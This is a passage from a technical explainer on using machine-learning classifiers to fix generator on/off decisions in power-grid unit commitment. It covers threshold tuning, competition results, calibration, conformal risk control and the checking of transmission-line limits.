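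The thresholds have to work for hundreds of validation cases at once. Putting them all into one problem would require a copy of the entire unit commitment problem for each case, which would probably be too large to solve. Fritz and colleagues therefore split the work between a small master problem, which proposes thresholds, and separate tests on the individual cases:

1. The master problem picks the thresholds that leave the fewest decisions free while meeting all the conditions collected so far. At the start there are none, so it can close every unit's interval and fix everything.
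2. The algorithm tests these thresholds on one validation case after another. If every case still has an acceptable schedule, the tuning is finished.
3. At the first case that fails, a further optimisation finds the smallest set of fixed values that would have to change to allow an acceptable schedule. It then rules out that set and looks for another, up to ten in all.
4. Each set becomes a group of conditions on the thresholds. To release a value that was fixed off at probability 0.45, the lower threshold must be at most 0.45. To release one that was fixed on at 0.60, the upper threshold must be at least 0.60. The master problem has to satisfy every condition in at least one of the groups, and the procedure returns to step 1.

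The new conditions are called cuts. The scheme is a form of logic-based Benders decomposition, a standard way to split a large problem into a master problem and subproblems.

In the three-generator system, the best schedule costs $10,300, so a tolerance of 10% allows up to $11,330. Suppose the master problem starts with both of B's thresholds at 0.5. Monday fails because B is off in hour 3. Releasing that one value lets Monday pass, with B starting in hour 3 instead of hour 2 and the schedule costing $11,200. The cut requires a lower threshold of at most 0.45, and the master problem can meet it by moving both thresholds to 0.4, which fixes all eight values. Monday then costs $11,200 and Tuesday, with B on all day, costs $11,300, so both pass.

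A tolerance of 5% limits the cost to $10,815. On Monday the solver now has to be able to run B in hour 2 as well, so the lower threshold can be at most 0.30. On Tuesday it must be able to keep B off in hour 1, so the upper threshold must be at least 0.60. The worst-misprediction rule gave the same interval, 0.30 to 0.60, which leaves three of the eight values free. The tolerance therefore determines whether a misprediction raises the cost enough that the variable must stay free.

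One detail concerns what "fewest decisions free" means. Minimising the width of the intervals would be the obvious choice, but predicted probabilities cluster near 0 and 1. For a unit that is usually off, an interval from 0 to 0.05 may leave far more decisions free than one from 0.2 to 0.8. Fritz and colleagues therefore minimise the expected number of predictions that fall inside the intervals:

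$$\min \sum_g \sum_t \Pr\big(\underline{\tau}_g \le \pi_{g,t} \le \overline{\tau}_g\big)$$

They estimate these probabilities from the validation cases, using a linear approximation that divides each unit's predictions for each hour into 20 groups. For simplicity and robustness, they use one pair of thresholds per unit instead of letting the thresholds differ by hour. Because the method explores at most ten sets per failure, the final thresholds may not be the best possible. The method ensures that these thresholds satisfy the tolerance on every validation case, but they may not satisfy it on a new one.

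### The EPRI competition

This approach won a competition that the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI) ran from 3 November 2025 to 9 March 2026. EPRI's *View from the TOP Webinar Series 2026* (2026) presents the competition as a way to find out whether AI could speed up production cost models, the simulations planners use to study how a grid would run over long periods. These simulations solve unit commitment repeatedly, so planners currently simplify them or wait a long time for results.

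EPRI gave entrants 2,620 solved cases from the Irish system. Their models had to predict on/off decisions over 72 hours from demand, solar and wind, and EPRI scored them on solution quality and speed in 504 unseen cases. An ordinary solver needs about 100 seconds per case, and the goal was about one second (Tang, 2026, *Operations Research Meets AI*). Tang expected a well-designed greedy algorithm to beat machine learning, because such algorithms are fast and always return a feasible schedule. Tang's greedy algorithm had an optimality gap of about 10%, and some of the machine-learning methods did better. Tang says the main difficulty for those methods is making their schedules feasible, because correcting a schedule too heavily can make it expensive.

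The greedy algorithm also exposed an error in UnitCommitment.jl, the software that had produced the training data. The software rejected one of the algorithm's valid schedules as infeasible. Tang traced the fault to a sign error in a published formula for units with a minimum up time of one hour, and the package's developers have since corrected it. The case is rare, so the error probably had little effect on the competition, but it shows that feasibility results depend on the model used to check the schedule.

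Triple Edge Energy's *Power optimisation methods are available. The data often isn't* (2026) reports that the winning team, from Imperial College London, reached about 91% of the maximum score. Triple Edge Energy, a company that works on flexible electricity demand, came seventh with 65%. Its method generated several candidate schedules, solved the dispatch for each and kept the cheapest. It found feasible schedules for 447 of the 504 cases. The failures were concentrated in cases with low demand and plentiful wind and sun, for which the training data had no close match. The problem in those hours was probably that the units that were on produced too much, rather than a shortage of generators.

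### Results on the Irish system

Fritz and colleagues ran a new experiment on the published data, which by their count contain 2,621 cases. They used 60% for training, 20% for tuning the thresholds and the remaining 525 cases for testing. The commercial solver Gurobi took 60 seconds on average to solve the full problem to an optimality gap of 0.25%, and almost 16 minutes for the hardest case.

They tested every rule with two classifiers. The nearest-neighbour classifier averages the 50 most similar past schedules. CatBoost, which they had used in the competition, builds a series of small decision trees, each correcting errors left by the earlier ones. They trained a separate CatBoost model with 1,475 trees for each generator.

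The results for the nearest-neighbour classifier were:

| Rule | Feasible cases | Mean gap | Worst gap | Mean speed-up | Share fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fix everything at 0.5 | 11.05% | 78.84% | 99.40% | 421 | 100% |
| Constant, 0.1 and 0.9 | 100% | 2.73% | 96.04% | 13.9 | 86.1% |
| Constant, 0.05 and 0.95 | 100% | 0.58% | 46.62% | 6.8 | 81.6% |
| Constant, 0.01 and 0.99 | 100% | 0.21% | 1.13% | 4.1 | 74.4% |
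| Worst misprediction | 99.81% | 0.20% | 0.59% | 2.2 | 20.1% |
| Tuned, 10% tolerance | 98.67% | 1.56% | 74.35% | 60.3 | 87.5% |
| Tuned, 5% tolerance | 98.86% | 1.05% | 45.45% | 34.3 | 82.3% |
| Tuned, 1% tolerance | 99.81% | 0.48% | 6.63% | 20.8 | 78.8% |

And for CatBoost:

| Rule | Feasible cases | Mean gap | Worst gap | Mean speed-up | Share fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fix everything at 0.5 | 1.33% | 30.15% | 80.08% | 425 | 100% |
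| Constant, 0.1 and 0.9 | 96.00% | 1.50% | 92.70% | 73.0 | 94.1% |
| Constant, 0.05 and 0.95 | 99.05% | 0.80% | 90.80% | 35.9 | 91.8% |
| Constant, 0.01 and 0.99 | 99.62% | 0.22% | 3.55% | 12.5 | 86.5% |
| Worst misprediction | 95.62% | 0.39% | 33.35% | 36.1 | 88.0% |
| Tuned, 10% tolerance | 94.67% | 0.42% | 5.44% | 82.6 | 92.8% |
| Tuned, 5% tolerance | 96.00% | 0.41% | 5.09% | 71.7 | 92.5% |
| Tuned, 1% tolerance | 98.10% | 0.33% | 3.74% | 52.7 | 84.4% |

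Gaps and speed-ups cover only the feasible cases, so a rule does not lose speed or quality in these columns when it fails outright.

Fixing every on/off decision with a threshold of 0.5 is extremely fast but rarely produces a usable schedule. Only 7 of the 525 schedules were feasible with CatBoost, and 58 with the nearest-neighbour classifier. Those 58 were also very expensive, with a gap of 79%, which means a cost nearly five times the lower bound. Za'ter and colleagues did better with a network trained on more than 420,000 generated cases, but its rounded predictions were still feasible in less than a third of their 500 test cases.

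Thresholds of 0.1 and 0.9 leave only 6% to 14% of the decisions unfixed, which is enough to make all cases feasible with one classifier and 96% with the other. But the worst schedules that counted as feasible had gaps of 96% and 93%, so they cost about 25 and 14 times the lower bound. Fuel alone is unlikely to explain such costs, so these schedules probably left customers without power. Moving the thresholds to 0.01 and 0.99 reduced the worst gaps to 1.1% and 3.6%, but it also cut the mean speed-up by a factor of roughly three to six.

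Fritz and colleagues attribute the difference in feasibility between the classifiers to the fact that nearest-neighbour predictions come directly from past schedules. With thresholds of 0.1 and 0.9, neighbours that disagree with a fixed value carry less than 10% of the total weight. Suppose a unit has to run for at least three hours, and the rule fixed it as off in hour 5, on in hour 6 and off in hour 8. Neighbours that disagree with at least one of these values would carry less than 30% of the weight, so some past schedule would have to contain all three. But every past schedule satisfies the minimum up time, so the rule can't fix this combination. CatBoost lacks this protection because it doesn't assemble its predictions from complete schedules. The protection also weakens as the two thresholds approach 0.5, and it doesn't cover conflicts with what a unit was doing before the schedule began.

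Tuning can shrink the interval between a unit's thresholds to almost nothing, and that interval can lie anywhere between 0 and 1. This may be why the tuned thresholds caused failures with the nearest-neighbour classifier while the constant ones caused none. All of these failures violated minimum up or down times, so Fritz and colleagues suggest adjusting the fixed values to respect those times before the solver starts, but they did not test this. With CatBoost, 10 to 28 cases failed, and they don't report why.

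The share of decisions that the worst-misprediction rule fixes depends heavily on the classifier. It fixed 88% with CatBoost but only 20% with nearest neighbours, even though the nearest-neighbour intervals were narrower than 0.1 to 0.9. A likely reason is that a nearest-neighbour probability is exactly 0 whenever all 50 neighbours have the unit off. If the unit was actually on in even one such hour of the validation data, its lower threshold becomes 0. The rule can then never fix that unit off, because no probability is below 0.

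Tuned thresholds mainly reduce solve time. With nearest neighbours and a 1% tolerance, the average solve took 4.7 seconds with tuned thresholds and 10.2 seconds with constant thresholds of 0.1 and 0.9, even though the tuned thresholds fixed fewer decisions. Solve time therefore depends on which decisions stay free as well as how many. Constant thresholds leave free every decision the classifier is unsure about, including choices between similar generators, which can take a solver a long time to settle. Tuning can fix these choices because getting them wrong hardly affects the cost.

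The speed-ups in the tables are averages of the ratios for individual cases, so cases with very high ratios raise the average. A planner with a large batch of cases would care more about total time. With the 1% tolerance, nearest neighbours is about 13 times faster than the full solve in total time, compared with the average of 21 in the tables, and CatBoost is about 40 times faster, compared with 53.

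With CatBoost, the tuned thresholds with a 1% tolerance were about four times as fast as constant thresholds of 0.01 and 0.99 and had similar mean and worst gaps, but they made 10 cases infeasible instead of 2. An operator who can wait ten seconds per case might well prefer the constant thresholds. Compared with constant thresholds of 0.05 and 0.95, the tuned thresholds raised the number of infeasible cases from 5 to 10 but lowered the worst gap from 91% to under 4%. That is probably a good trade, since a solver reports an infeasible problem as infeasible but reports a very expensive schedule as a success.

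The tolerance did not hold reliably on new cases. With nearest neighbours, the worst gap was well above the tolerance at all three settings, and it was 74% when the tolerance was 10%. CatBoost stayed within the 10% tolerance in its feasible cases but exceeded the 1% tolerance.

### Changing the thresholds during the solve

All the rules so far set the thresholds before the solver starts. Sugishita, Grothey and McKinnon (2021), in *Pre-trained primal heuristics for unit commitment*, had already used a threshold that changes during the run. Their rule uses a number $\alpha$ between 0.5 and 1, and fixes a unit on if its predicted probability of being on is above $\alpha$ and off if that probability is below $1-\alpha$. The algorithm starts with a low $\alpha$, which fixes many decisions and leaves a small problem. If that problem is infeasible, or once the solver has finished it, the algorithm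 raises $\alpha$, which frees more decisions. On one case with 200 generators, the solver finished in about 30 seconds with a low threshold, but the schedule was far from the best. Higher thresholds gave better schedules but took much longer.

Sugishita and colleagues compute a lower bound on the cost of the full problem in parallel on a separate processor. They use Dantzig-Wolfe decomposition, which splits the problem into one small problem per generator and coordinates them through prices. The algorithm stops when the cost of its best schedule is within the chosen gap of this bound. This gap includes any cost added by wrong fixing, unlike the gap that a solver reports for a reduced problem.

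They trained the network on cases that they could solve in 24 hours on eight processor cores, and tested it on 40 cases with demand from a different year. The method reached a gap of 0.1% in all 40 cases for each system size. With 1,000 generators, this took 90 seconds on average, compared with 145 seconds for the decomposition without a trained model. The commercial solver CPLEX, working on the full problem, reached that gap in only 7 of the 40 cases within 20 minutes. For a looser gap of 0.5%, the trained model helped little on the larger systems. The tests were easier than the Irish ones in one respect, because supply could exceed demand without breaking a constraint.

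Yang and colleagues repeatedly change which decisions are free. They first turn the network's prediction into a complete feasible schedule. The solver may then change the decisions the network was least confident about, while the others stay fixed at their values in that schedule. A second network chooses a new set to free, and the process repeats until time runs out. The current schedule is always a solution to the reduced problem, so the problem is never infeasible and the cost never rises. A wrong value fixed in one round can be freed in the next. Networks trained on systems of 80 units outperformed a commercial solver on a system of 1,080 units.

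Fritz and colleagues suggest extending their method to let the solver overrule a limited number of fixed values, for example 20 per case. In the three-generator system, allowing one change would have prevented the shortage that a cut-off of 0.5 caused on Monday, and allowing two would have given the best schedule.

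## What can a confidence threshold guarantee, and what can it not?

An operator who fixes only predictions with at least 99% confidence might conclude that the resulting schedule is 99% safe. That conclusion mixes up four claims:

- A particular fixed value is probably right.
- All the fixed values are right together.
- The reduced problem has a feasible schedule.
- The best schedule in the reduced problem costs little more than the best one overall.

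A fixed value is "right" here if it equals the value in the reference schedule, which the solver found for the full problem. If all the fixed values are right, the reference schedule is still available, so the reduced problem is feasible and its best schedule costs no more than the reference. This can also happen when some fixed values are wrong, as the harmless swap of units B and B2 showed. A feasible schedule can still be expensive, since it may shed load.

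### Calibration

A classifier is calibrated if its predicted probabilities match observed frequencies. Among all the units and hours to which it gives a probability of 0.99, the unit should be on in 99% of the reference schedules:

$$\Pr\big(u^*_{g,t} = 1 \mid \pi_{g,t} = p\big) = p$$

One can check a classifier's calibration by grouping its predictions for solved cases by probability and counting how often the units in each group were on. With a calibrated classifier and thresholds of 0.01 and 0.99, at most 1% of the fixed values are wrong on average. The share is usually smaller because many probabilities are much closer to 0 or 1 than the thresholds are.

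Calibration supports the claim about a single value, but only as an average over all cases given the same probability. Suppose generator B runs at 7 p.m. on 99% of the days in a year, and a crude classifier ignores the forecast and gives B a 0.99 probability of being on every evening. The classifier is perfectly calibrated, but an operator with an upper threshold of 0.98 would fix B to "on" every evening, including the three or four when the wind is so strong that B's minimum output is surplus.

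Errors can also be concentrated in the same decision. Suppose the classifier gives 0.99 confidence to the same hundred on/off decisions each day, and 99 are always right and one is always wrong. It is calibrated over the hundred but makes the same mistake every day. Checking calibration separately for each unit and season would expose this, but each check would have far fewer cases.

### From one value to 2,900

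With nearest neighbours and a 1% tolerance, Fritz and colleagues fixed 78.8% of the 3,672 commitment variables, or about 2,900 per case. Suppose each fixed value is right with probability 0.999 and the errors are independent. The probability that all of them are right is

$$0.999^{2900} \approx 0.055$$

So about 95% of cases contain at least one wrong value, and the average case contains about three.

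The union bound gives a guarantee without assuming independence. It rests on the fact that the chance of at least one error can't exceed the sum of the individual chances:

$$\Pr(\text{at least one wrong}) \le \sum_i \Pr(\text{value } i \text{ wrong})$$

To keep the chance of any error below 1% with 2,900 fixed values, the average error rate must be at most 0.01/2,900, about 3.45 in a million.

| Error rate per value | Wrong values per case | All right, if errors are independent | All right, by the union bound |
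|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 29 | practically never | no guarantee |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2.9 | 5.5% | no guarantee |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.29 | 75% | at least 71% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.029 | 97% | at least 97% |
| 3.45 in 1,000,000 | 0.01 | 99% | at least 99% |

A threshold of 0.9999966 would be meaningless for a classifier trained on a few thousand schedules, because that is too little data to estimate probabilities so precisely. Confirming the error rate it implies for one unit in one hour, at 95% confidence, would take about 870,000 independent cases without an error, or more than 2,300 years at one case a day.

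### Clustered errors and harmless errors

These figures overstate the danger, partly because errors cluster. If the classifier predicts a unit's start three hours too late, it gets three values wrong at once, and it probably gets other units wrong in the same hours because they have to make up the difference. An average of 2.9 errors per case could mean 29 errors in one case out of ten and none in the other nine. It could even mean that all 2,900 values are wrong in one case out of a thousand and right in all the others. Error rates for individual values therefore put almost no limit on the chance that all the values in a case are right, which in this example could be anywhere from 0 to 99.9%.

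Many errors are also harmless. The large test systems of Xavier and colleagues had about 20,600 commitment variables on average. Their method fixed 74% of these and required another 19% to match the unit's status in the next hour. These decisions were right 99.8% of the time, which still leaves around 39 wrong ones per case. If errors were independent, a case with none would be practically impossible. Yet they observed no loss of solution quality, so requiring every decision to be right is much stricter than a good schedule needs.

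Prediction errors cluster in unusual cases, such as days with low demand and strong wind, when the remaining units may also have the least room to compensate. A predicted probability measures only how likely an error is, not how much damage it would do.

The standard network that Ramesh and Li trained was right 99% of the time on the 500-bus system, but fixing its confident predictions made the scheduling problem infeasible on 13 of 270 days.

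### A predictor with a "performance guarantee"

Some methods come with a mathematical guarantee, and it matters which of the four claims the guarantee covers. *Unit Commitment Predictor With a Performance Guarantee* (Pourahmadi and Kazempour, 2023) trains a support vector machine for each unit and hour. This classifier calculates a score $f(x)$ from the demand and wind forecasts $x$, and predicts "on" if the score is positive and "off" if it is negative. The paper gives two guarantees, one about the training data and one about prediction errors.

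The training-data guarantee limits the chance that the next case has an optimal schedule that never occurred in training. Let $H$ be the number of solved cases and $H_1$ the number of schedules that occurred exactly once. With confidence $1-\epsilon$, and with the constant rounded to 4.56,

$$\Pr(\text{new schedule}) \le \frac{H_1}{H} + 4.56\,\sqrt{\frac{\ln(3/\epsilon)}{H}}$$

The first term is based on the idea that if many schedules have turned up only once, many more probably haven't turned up yet. For a 118-bus system with 19 generators, 5,000 solved cases gave a bound of 12% at 90% confidence. Nearly all of this comes from the second term, which is 11.9% for any 5,000 cases. Reducing that term to 1% would take about 700,000 solved cases.

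This bound helps decide when to stop collecting data, but it doesn't cover the prediction. The classifiers can predict a different schedule even when the right one is in the training data. Because each unit and hour has its own classifier, their predictions can even combine into a schedule that no training case contains.

The guarantee on prediction errors uses the hinge loss. With $y = 1$ for a unit that should be on and $y = -1$ for one that should be off, the loss is

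$$\ell = \max\big(0,\; 1 - y\, f(x)\big)$$

The training loss is zero when the prediction is right by a clear margin and at least 1 when it is wrong, so the average loss is an upper limit on the error rate. Training minimises the average loss plus a penalty on complicated boundaries between "on" and "off". Under certain conditions, this is equivalent to minimising the highest average loss over all data distributions within some distance of the training data. The minimum that training reaches is an upper limit on the average loss for new data if the new data's distribution lies within that distance.

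The operator has no direct way to know whether it does. Pourahmadi and Kazempour choose the penalty by cross-validation, picking the value that predicts best on held-back parts of the training data. They don't derive it from a measured distance to future conditions. In their tests on a 6-bus system, the loss still stayed below the limit on two test sets, one close to the training data and one further away.

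Even when the condition holds, the guarantee covers one unit in one hour, averaged over many cases. The 118-bus system has 19 units and 24 hours to schedule, so it needs 456 predictions per day. The average hinge loss for each prediction would have to be about 0.00002 for the union bound to limit the chance of any error that day to 1%.

Neither guarantee covers feasibility or cost. When Pourahmadi and Kazempour fixed every on/off decision at its predicted value on the 118-bus system, the schedules cost about 5% more than those from the full problem. They mainly use the predictions as a warm start, so the solver can still change them to reach a near-optimal cost. To keep schedules feasible, they replace any prediction that breaks minimum up or down times with the closest schedule from the training data, and they allow load shedding and wind curtailment so that the power-flow constraints always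 have a solution.

### Testing whole cases

One can run the whole procedure on solved cases and count how many fail, instead of combining thousands of small probabilities. The count accounts for any clustering of errors and excludes errors that do no harm.

A threshold's failure rate must be measured on cases that were not used to set it. Fritz and colleagues adjust 102 thresholds, two for each of the 51 units, until every validation case has an acceptable schedule, so the lack of failures shows only that the thresholds work on those cases. With the 1% tolerance, nearest neighbours still produced one infeasible problem in the 525 test cases, and CatBoost produced ten.

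A clean test does say something about future cases, though less than one might expect. If each case fails with probability $p$, the chance of no failures in 525 independent cases is $(1-p)^{525}$. This falls to 5% when

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/525} \approx 0.57\%$$

If a test of 525 cases produces no failures, it shows at 95% confidence that the failure rate is at most 0.57%, because any higher rate would have made a perfect result less than 5% likely. For an operator who solves one case a day, that limit still allows about two failures a year. One failure in the 525 cases raises the limit to 0.90%, or about three failures a year, and ten raise it to 3.2%, or about twelve a year. Lowering the limit to one failure a year would take about 1,100 cases without a failure, and lowering it to one in ten years would take about 11,000.

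This calculation has two conditions that are easy to break. First, the cases must be independent draws from the conditions in which the operator will use the method. Overlapping 72-hour windows from the same winter contain less information than the same number of independent cases. Second, the operator must choose the rule before seeing the test results. Fritz and colleagues report results for eight fixing rules with each of two classifiers. If all 16 combinations had a true failure rate of 0.57% and their results were unrelated, there would be a 56% chance that at least one of them passed all 525 cases. In practice the results would be related because every rule is tested on the same cases, but choosing the best combination after seeing the results still makes that combination look safer than it is.

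### Conformal risk control

A threshold can also be chosen to keep the failure rate below a target on average, using an argument about ranks. With nearest neighbours and thresholds of 0.01 and 0.99, all 525 test cases were feasible and the worst optimality gap was 1.13%. If the next case comes from the same population, it is equally likely to take any place in a ranking of all 526 from best to worst. The chance that it is worse than the other 525 is therefore at most 1/526, or 0.19%. This is lower than the 0.57% above because it is an average, whereas 0.57% is a limit with 95% confidence.

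Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, turn this argument into a general procedure. It needs a setting $\lambda$ that makes a method more cautious as it increases, and a loss $L_i(\lambda)$ for each case that is at most $B$ and never rises as $\lambda$ increases. It also needs $n$ calibration cases. The procedure chooses the least cautious setting that meets a slightly tightened target:

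$$\hat\lambda = \inf\Big\{\lambda : \frac{n}{n+1}\,\hat R_n(\lambda) + \frac{B}{n+1} \le \alpha\Big\}, \qquad \hat R_n(\lambda) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n L_i(\lambda)$$

The expected loss on the next case is then at most the target:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[L_{n+1}(\hat\lambda)\big] \le \alpha$$

For fixed commitments, one could set the thresholds at $0.5-\lambda$ and $0.5+\lambda$. At $\lambda = 0$ the operator fixes practically everything, and at $\lambda = 0.5$ nothing. The loss is 1 if the reduced problem is infeasible and 0 if it is feasible. It can't rise with $\lambda$, because a higher $\lambda$ only releases fixed values, and releasing a value can't make a feasible problem infeasible. If $k(\lambda)$ of the calibration cases are infeasible, the condition becomes

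$$\frac{k(\lambda)+1}{n+1} \le \alpha$$

The extra 1 counts the next case as a failure in advance. If the next case were already known, we could take the lowest $\lambda$ at which at most a share $\alpha$ of all $n+1$ cases fail. The next case is equally likely to be any one of them, so its chance of failing at that $\lambda$ is at most $\alpha$. Because the procedure counts the next case as a failure, the $\lambda$ it selects is at least as high, and raising $\lambda$ can't increase the loss.

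The CatBoost results show how this would work if the 525 test cases had served as the calibration set and the operator had considered only these settings:

| Thresholds | Infeasible cases | (Infeasible + 1)/526 | Mean speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 and 0.9 | 21 | 4.18% | 73.0 |
| 0.05 and 0.95 | 5 | 1.14% | 35.9 |
| 0.01 and 0.99 | 2 | 0.57% | 12.5 |
| Nothing fixed | 0 | 0.19% | 1 |

For a target of 2%, the procedure would choose thresholds of 0.05 and 0.95. For 1%, it would choose 0.01 and 0.99, with about a third of the speed-up. With 525 calibration cases, the lowest rate it can certify is 0.19%, even if none of them contains an error. For a target of 0.1%, it would therefore use the most cautious setting and fix no decisions. An operator would need at least 999 calibration cases to certify 0.1%.

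The guarantee covers only what the loss measures. With thresholds of 0.05 and 0.95, the worst CatBoost schedule that counted as feasible had a gap of 91%. To control cost as well, one could set the loss to 1 if the reduced problem is infeasible or its best schedule costs over 1% more than the reference. This loss also can't increase as $\lambda$ increases, as long as the solver finds the best schedule each time.

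With a time limit, a more cautious setting can increase the loss, because freeing more variables can leave the solver with a worse schedule when time runs out. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that their guarantee can fail badly for such losses. Their remedy is to assign each setting the highest loss found at that setting or any more cautious one, which is safe but may force the operator to fix very few variables. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) extends the method to stable procedures, roughly those where adding one more case barely changes the outcome of the calibration.

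### Which cases can serve for calibration

The argument about ranks requires the calibration cases and the next case to be exchangeable, meaning that reordering them doesn't change their joint distribution. Independent draws from one distribution are exchangeable, but consecutive days on a power grid generally aren't, because January resembles February more than July. Randomly splitting a year of cases makes the two parts exchangeable with each other, but not with tomorrow's case, which isn't a random draw from last year. Angelopoulos and colleagues show how to reweight the calibration cases when the change in conditions is known, and they bound how much the guarantee can weaken when it isn't.

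The calibration set must also be separate from the data used for training and tuning. In *When Does Learned Constraint Selection Pay in Security-Constrained Optimisation?*, Kazemi and Kazemtabrizi (2026) used conformal risk control to choose which line limits to keep. When they also ranked the limits using the calibration cases, the method missed a necessary limit in 16.4% of new cases, against a target of 5%.

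The tuned thresholds of Fritz and colleagues would need a third set of cases for the same reason. One could start from those thresholds, widen every unit's interval by the same amount $\lambda$, and choose $\lambda$ on cases not used in the tuning.

### An average, not a promise about tomorrow

A failure rate of at most 1% is an average over all kinds of days. Suppose 5% of days combine low demand with strong wind, and every failure happens on one of them. The failure rate on those days can then be 20% while the overall rate stays at 1%. If the forecast shows that tomorrow is such a day, the operator cannot assume that the risk of failure is at most 1%.

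Li, Klamkin and colleagues report this kind of imbalance in *Tightening optimality gap with confidence through conformal prediction* (2025). They predict an interval for the optimal cost of a dispatch problem by starting from upper and lower bounds that are always valid and narrowing them until they contain the true cost about 90% of the time. A simpler version of their method came close to that target overall, but it was right only about half the time on the 5% of cases with the tightest initial bounds. It subtracted the same amount from every interval, which removed most or all of the short ones. They found the problem only because they checked that group separately, and they largely fixed it by setting a minimum interval length.

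The guarantee is also an average over calibration sets, and an operator has only one. *Bridging Conformal Prediction and Scenario Optimization* (2026) distinguishes this from a stronger guarantee, that the risk stays below its limit with a stated confidence over the choice of calibration cases. With 525 calibration cases and a 1% target, conformal risk control accepts up to four infeasible cases, but up to about one calibration set in twenty would then lead to a true failure rate above 1.7%. An operator who wants 95% confidence that the rate is below 1% can accept only one infeasible case.

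### Related uses in optimisation

No published study appears to have used conformal risk control to choose which commitment variables to fix. Kazemi and Kazemtabrizi come closest, but they certify only the line limits. They predict and repair the unit commitment schedule without a conformal guarantee.

Other researchers have used conformal methods to assess cost, because fixing decisions hides how far a schedule is from the true optimum. Li and colleagues, whose problems had no on/off decisions, narrowed the average interval for the optimal cost from 3.9% to 1.0% of that cost on a 1,354-bus system. *Learning-Based Hierarchical Approach for Fast Mixed-Integer Optimization* (2025) covers problems with whole-number variables and bounds how much a learned method's solution costs above the optimum. Its bounds are much tighter than those from a relaxation, but up to a chosen share of them may be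 wrong, whereas a relaxation's bounds always hold. *Conformal Prediction for Early Stopping in Mixed Integer Optimization* (2026) uses conformal prediction to decide when a solver can stop, given an acceptable error and an acceptable probability of exceeding it.

Guarantees are harder to obtain when the model replaces a constraint. In *Conformal Mixed-Integer Constraint Learning with Feasibility Guarantees*, Ovalle, Biegler and colleagues (2025) consider problems in which a trained model replaces a constraint that nobody can write down, such as one involving the output of a chemical reactor. They add a safety margin based on the model's past errors. In 100 reactor problems with different costs, the solutions met the true constraint at least 90% of the time, as intended, while solutions based on a single model without the margin met it less than 90% of the time.

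The proof by Ovalle and colleagues assumes that, among decisions that truly satisfy the constraint, the margin is equally likely to cover the model's error whether or not the optimiser's version of the constraint accepts the decision. They acknowledge that this assumption could fail. An optimiser looks for the cheapest decision the model allows, and a decision may look cheap because the model underestimates what is wrong with it. Thind, Liang and colleagues (2026) found in *Selected-Risk Calibration for Feasibility at Returned Decisions* that a margin covering about 90% of random inputs covered as few as 17% of the decisions the optimiser returned. They therefore calibrate on returned decisions, running the optimiser on a sample of problems and checking each result against the true constraint.

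Fixing only the on/off decisions avoids this difficulty because the reduced problem keeps all the real constraints, but dropping a line limit as well reintroduces it.

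## What happens when a critical transmission line is predicted to be harmless?

If a classifier wrongly marks a critical line as harmless, the solver still returns a schedule and reports success, because dropping the line's limit can't make a feasible problem infeasible. Wrongly fixing a generator on or off can make the problem infeasible, which alerts the operator to the error.

### An overload that nobody reports

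Suppose a line that carries at most 90 MW connects unit A in the three-generator system to units B and C and all the customers. Demand is 70, 130, 150 and 110 MW, as in the original example.

| Hour | Demand | A and B without the limit | A and B with the limit | Extra cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70 MW | 70 MW, off | 70 MW, off | $0 |
| 2 | 130 MW | 100 MW, 30 MW | 90 MW, 40 MW | $100 |
| 3 | 150 MW | 100 MW, 50 MW | 90 MW, 60 MW | $100 |
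| 4 | 110 MW | 80 MW, 30 MW | 80 MW, 30 MW | $0 |

Without the limit, the solver returns the $10,300 schedule, which overloads the line by 10 MW in hours 2 and 3. The cheapest valid schedule costs $10,500, because B has to replace 10 MW of A's output in each of those hours at an extra $10 per megawatt-hour. The solver reports an optimality gap of zero for the overloaded schedule.

This mistake is easy to correct because the on/off decisions are right and B has room to produce more. Correcting it is harder when the operator has also fixed a generator wrongly. Suppose demand in hour 3 is 155 MW and the operator fixes C off. Without the line limit, A produces 100 MW and B produces 55 MW, so C seems unnecessary. Once the operator restores the limit, A and B can deliver only 90 + 60 = 150 MW, so the problem is infeasible.

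With C free to run, the solver would have used A at 90 MW, B at 55 MW and C at 10 MW, at a cost of $4,050 for the hour. With C fixed off and load shedding allowed at MISO's $10,000 per megawatt-hour, the 5 MWh of unserved load adds $50,000. The decision to fix C off is what needs to change, although an operator who sees the problem fail just after restoring the limit might blame the limit. Testing fixed commitments without the line limits therefore proves little.

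### Solve, check, add limits, solve again

The remedy is the loop that Xavier and colleagues used:

1. Solve the reduced problem with the limits the classifier kept.
2. Calculate the flow on every line in every hour, both with the whole network in service and after each possible failure.
3. If every flow is within its limit, stop.
4. Otherwise, add the limits that the schedule exceeded and go back to step 1.

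In the example, the check shows 100 MW flowing on a line with a 90 MW limit in hours 2 and 3. Adding the limit for those two hours gives the $10,500 schedule, which passes the check.

Step 2 has to include failures because a line can be safe until another one trips. Suppose two identical lines of 60 MW each connect A to the customers. When A produces 100 MW, each line carries 50 MW, but if one fails, the other carries all 100 MW. In general, if line $k$ fails, the flow on line $l$ becomes

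$$f_l + \Psi_{l,k}\, f_k$$

where $f_l$ and $f_k$ are the flows before the failure and $\Psi_{l,k}$ is the share of line $k$'s flow that moves to line $l$. In the example $\Psi_{l,k}$ is 1, so the result is 50 + 1 × 50 = 100 MW. The check involves a great many such calculations on a large network, but each is simple arithmetic and none requires another optimisation.

Because the reduced problem is a relaxation, if its cheapest schedule passes the check, that schedule is also the cheapest for the problem with all the limits. The solver's lower bound also remains valid, so a schedule that passes with a reported gap of 0.25% is within 0.25% of the true optimum. Fixing commitments, by contrast, can make the reported gap too small. If the operator has also fixed commitments, both guarantees apply only among schedules that agree with the fixed values.

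The loop must end, because each round adds at least one limit and there are finitely many. It can still be slow, because every round solves another unit commitment problem. With the loop in place, the classifier serves only to reduce the number of rounds. Awadalla (2023) tested the loop in *Data-Driven Constraint Learning and Screening for Operations of Sustainable Power Systems*, using single-hour problems for a 73-bus system with 26,896 line limits, most of which apply when some other line fails. Starting with no limits, the loop needed up to four rounds and took 4% to 11% longer than solving the full problem. Starting with limits predicted by a nearest-neighbour classifier, it took as little as 43% of the full problem's time. On a 118-bus system, the loop took 33% to 39% of the full problem's time without predictions and about 12% with them.

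### A limit can matter without being reached

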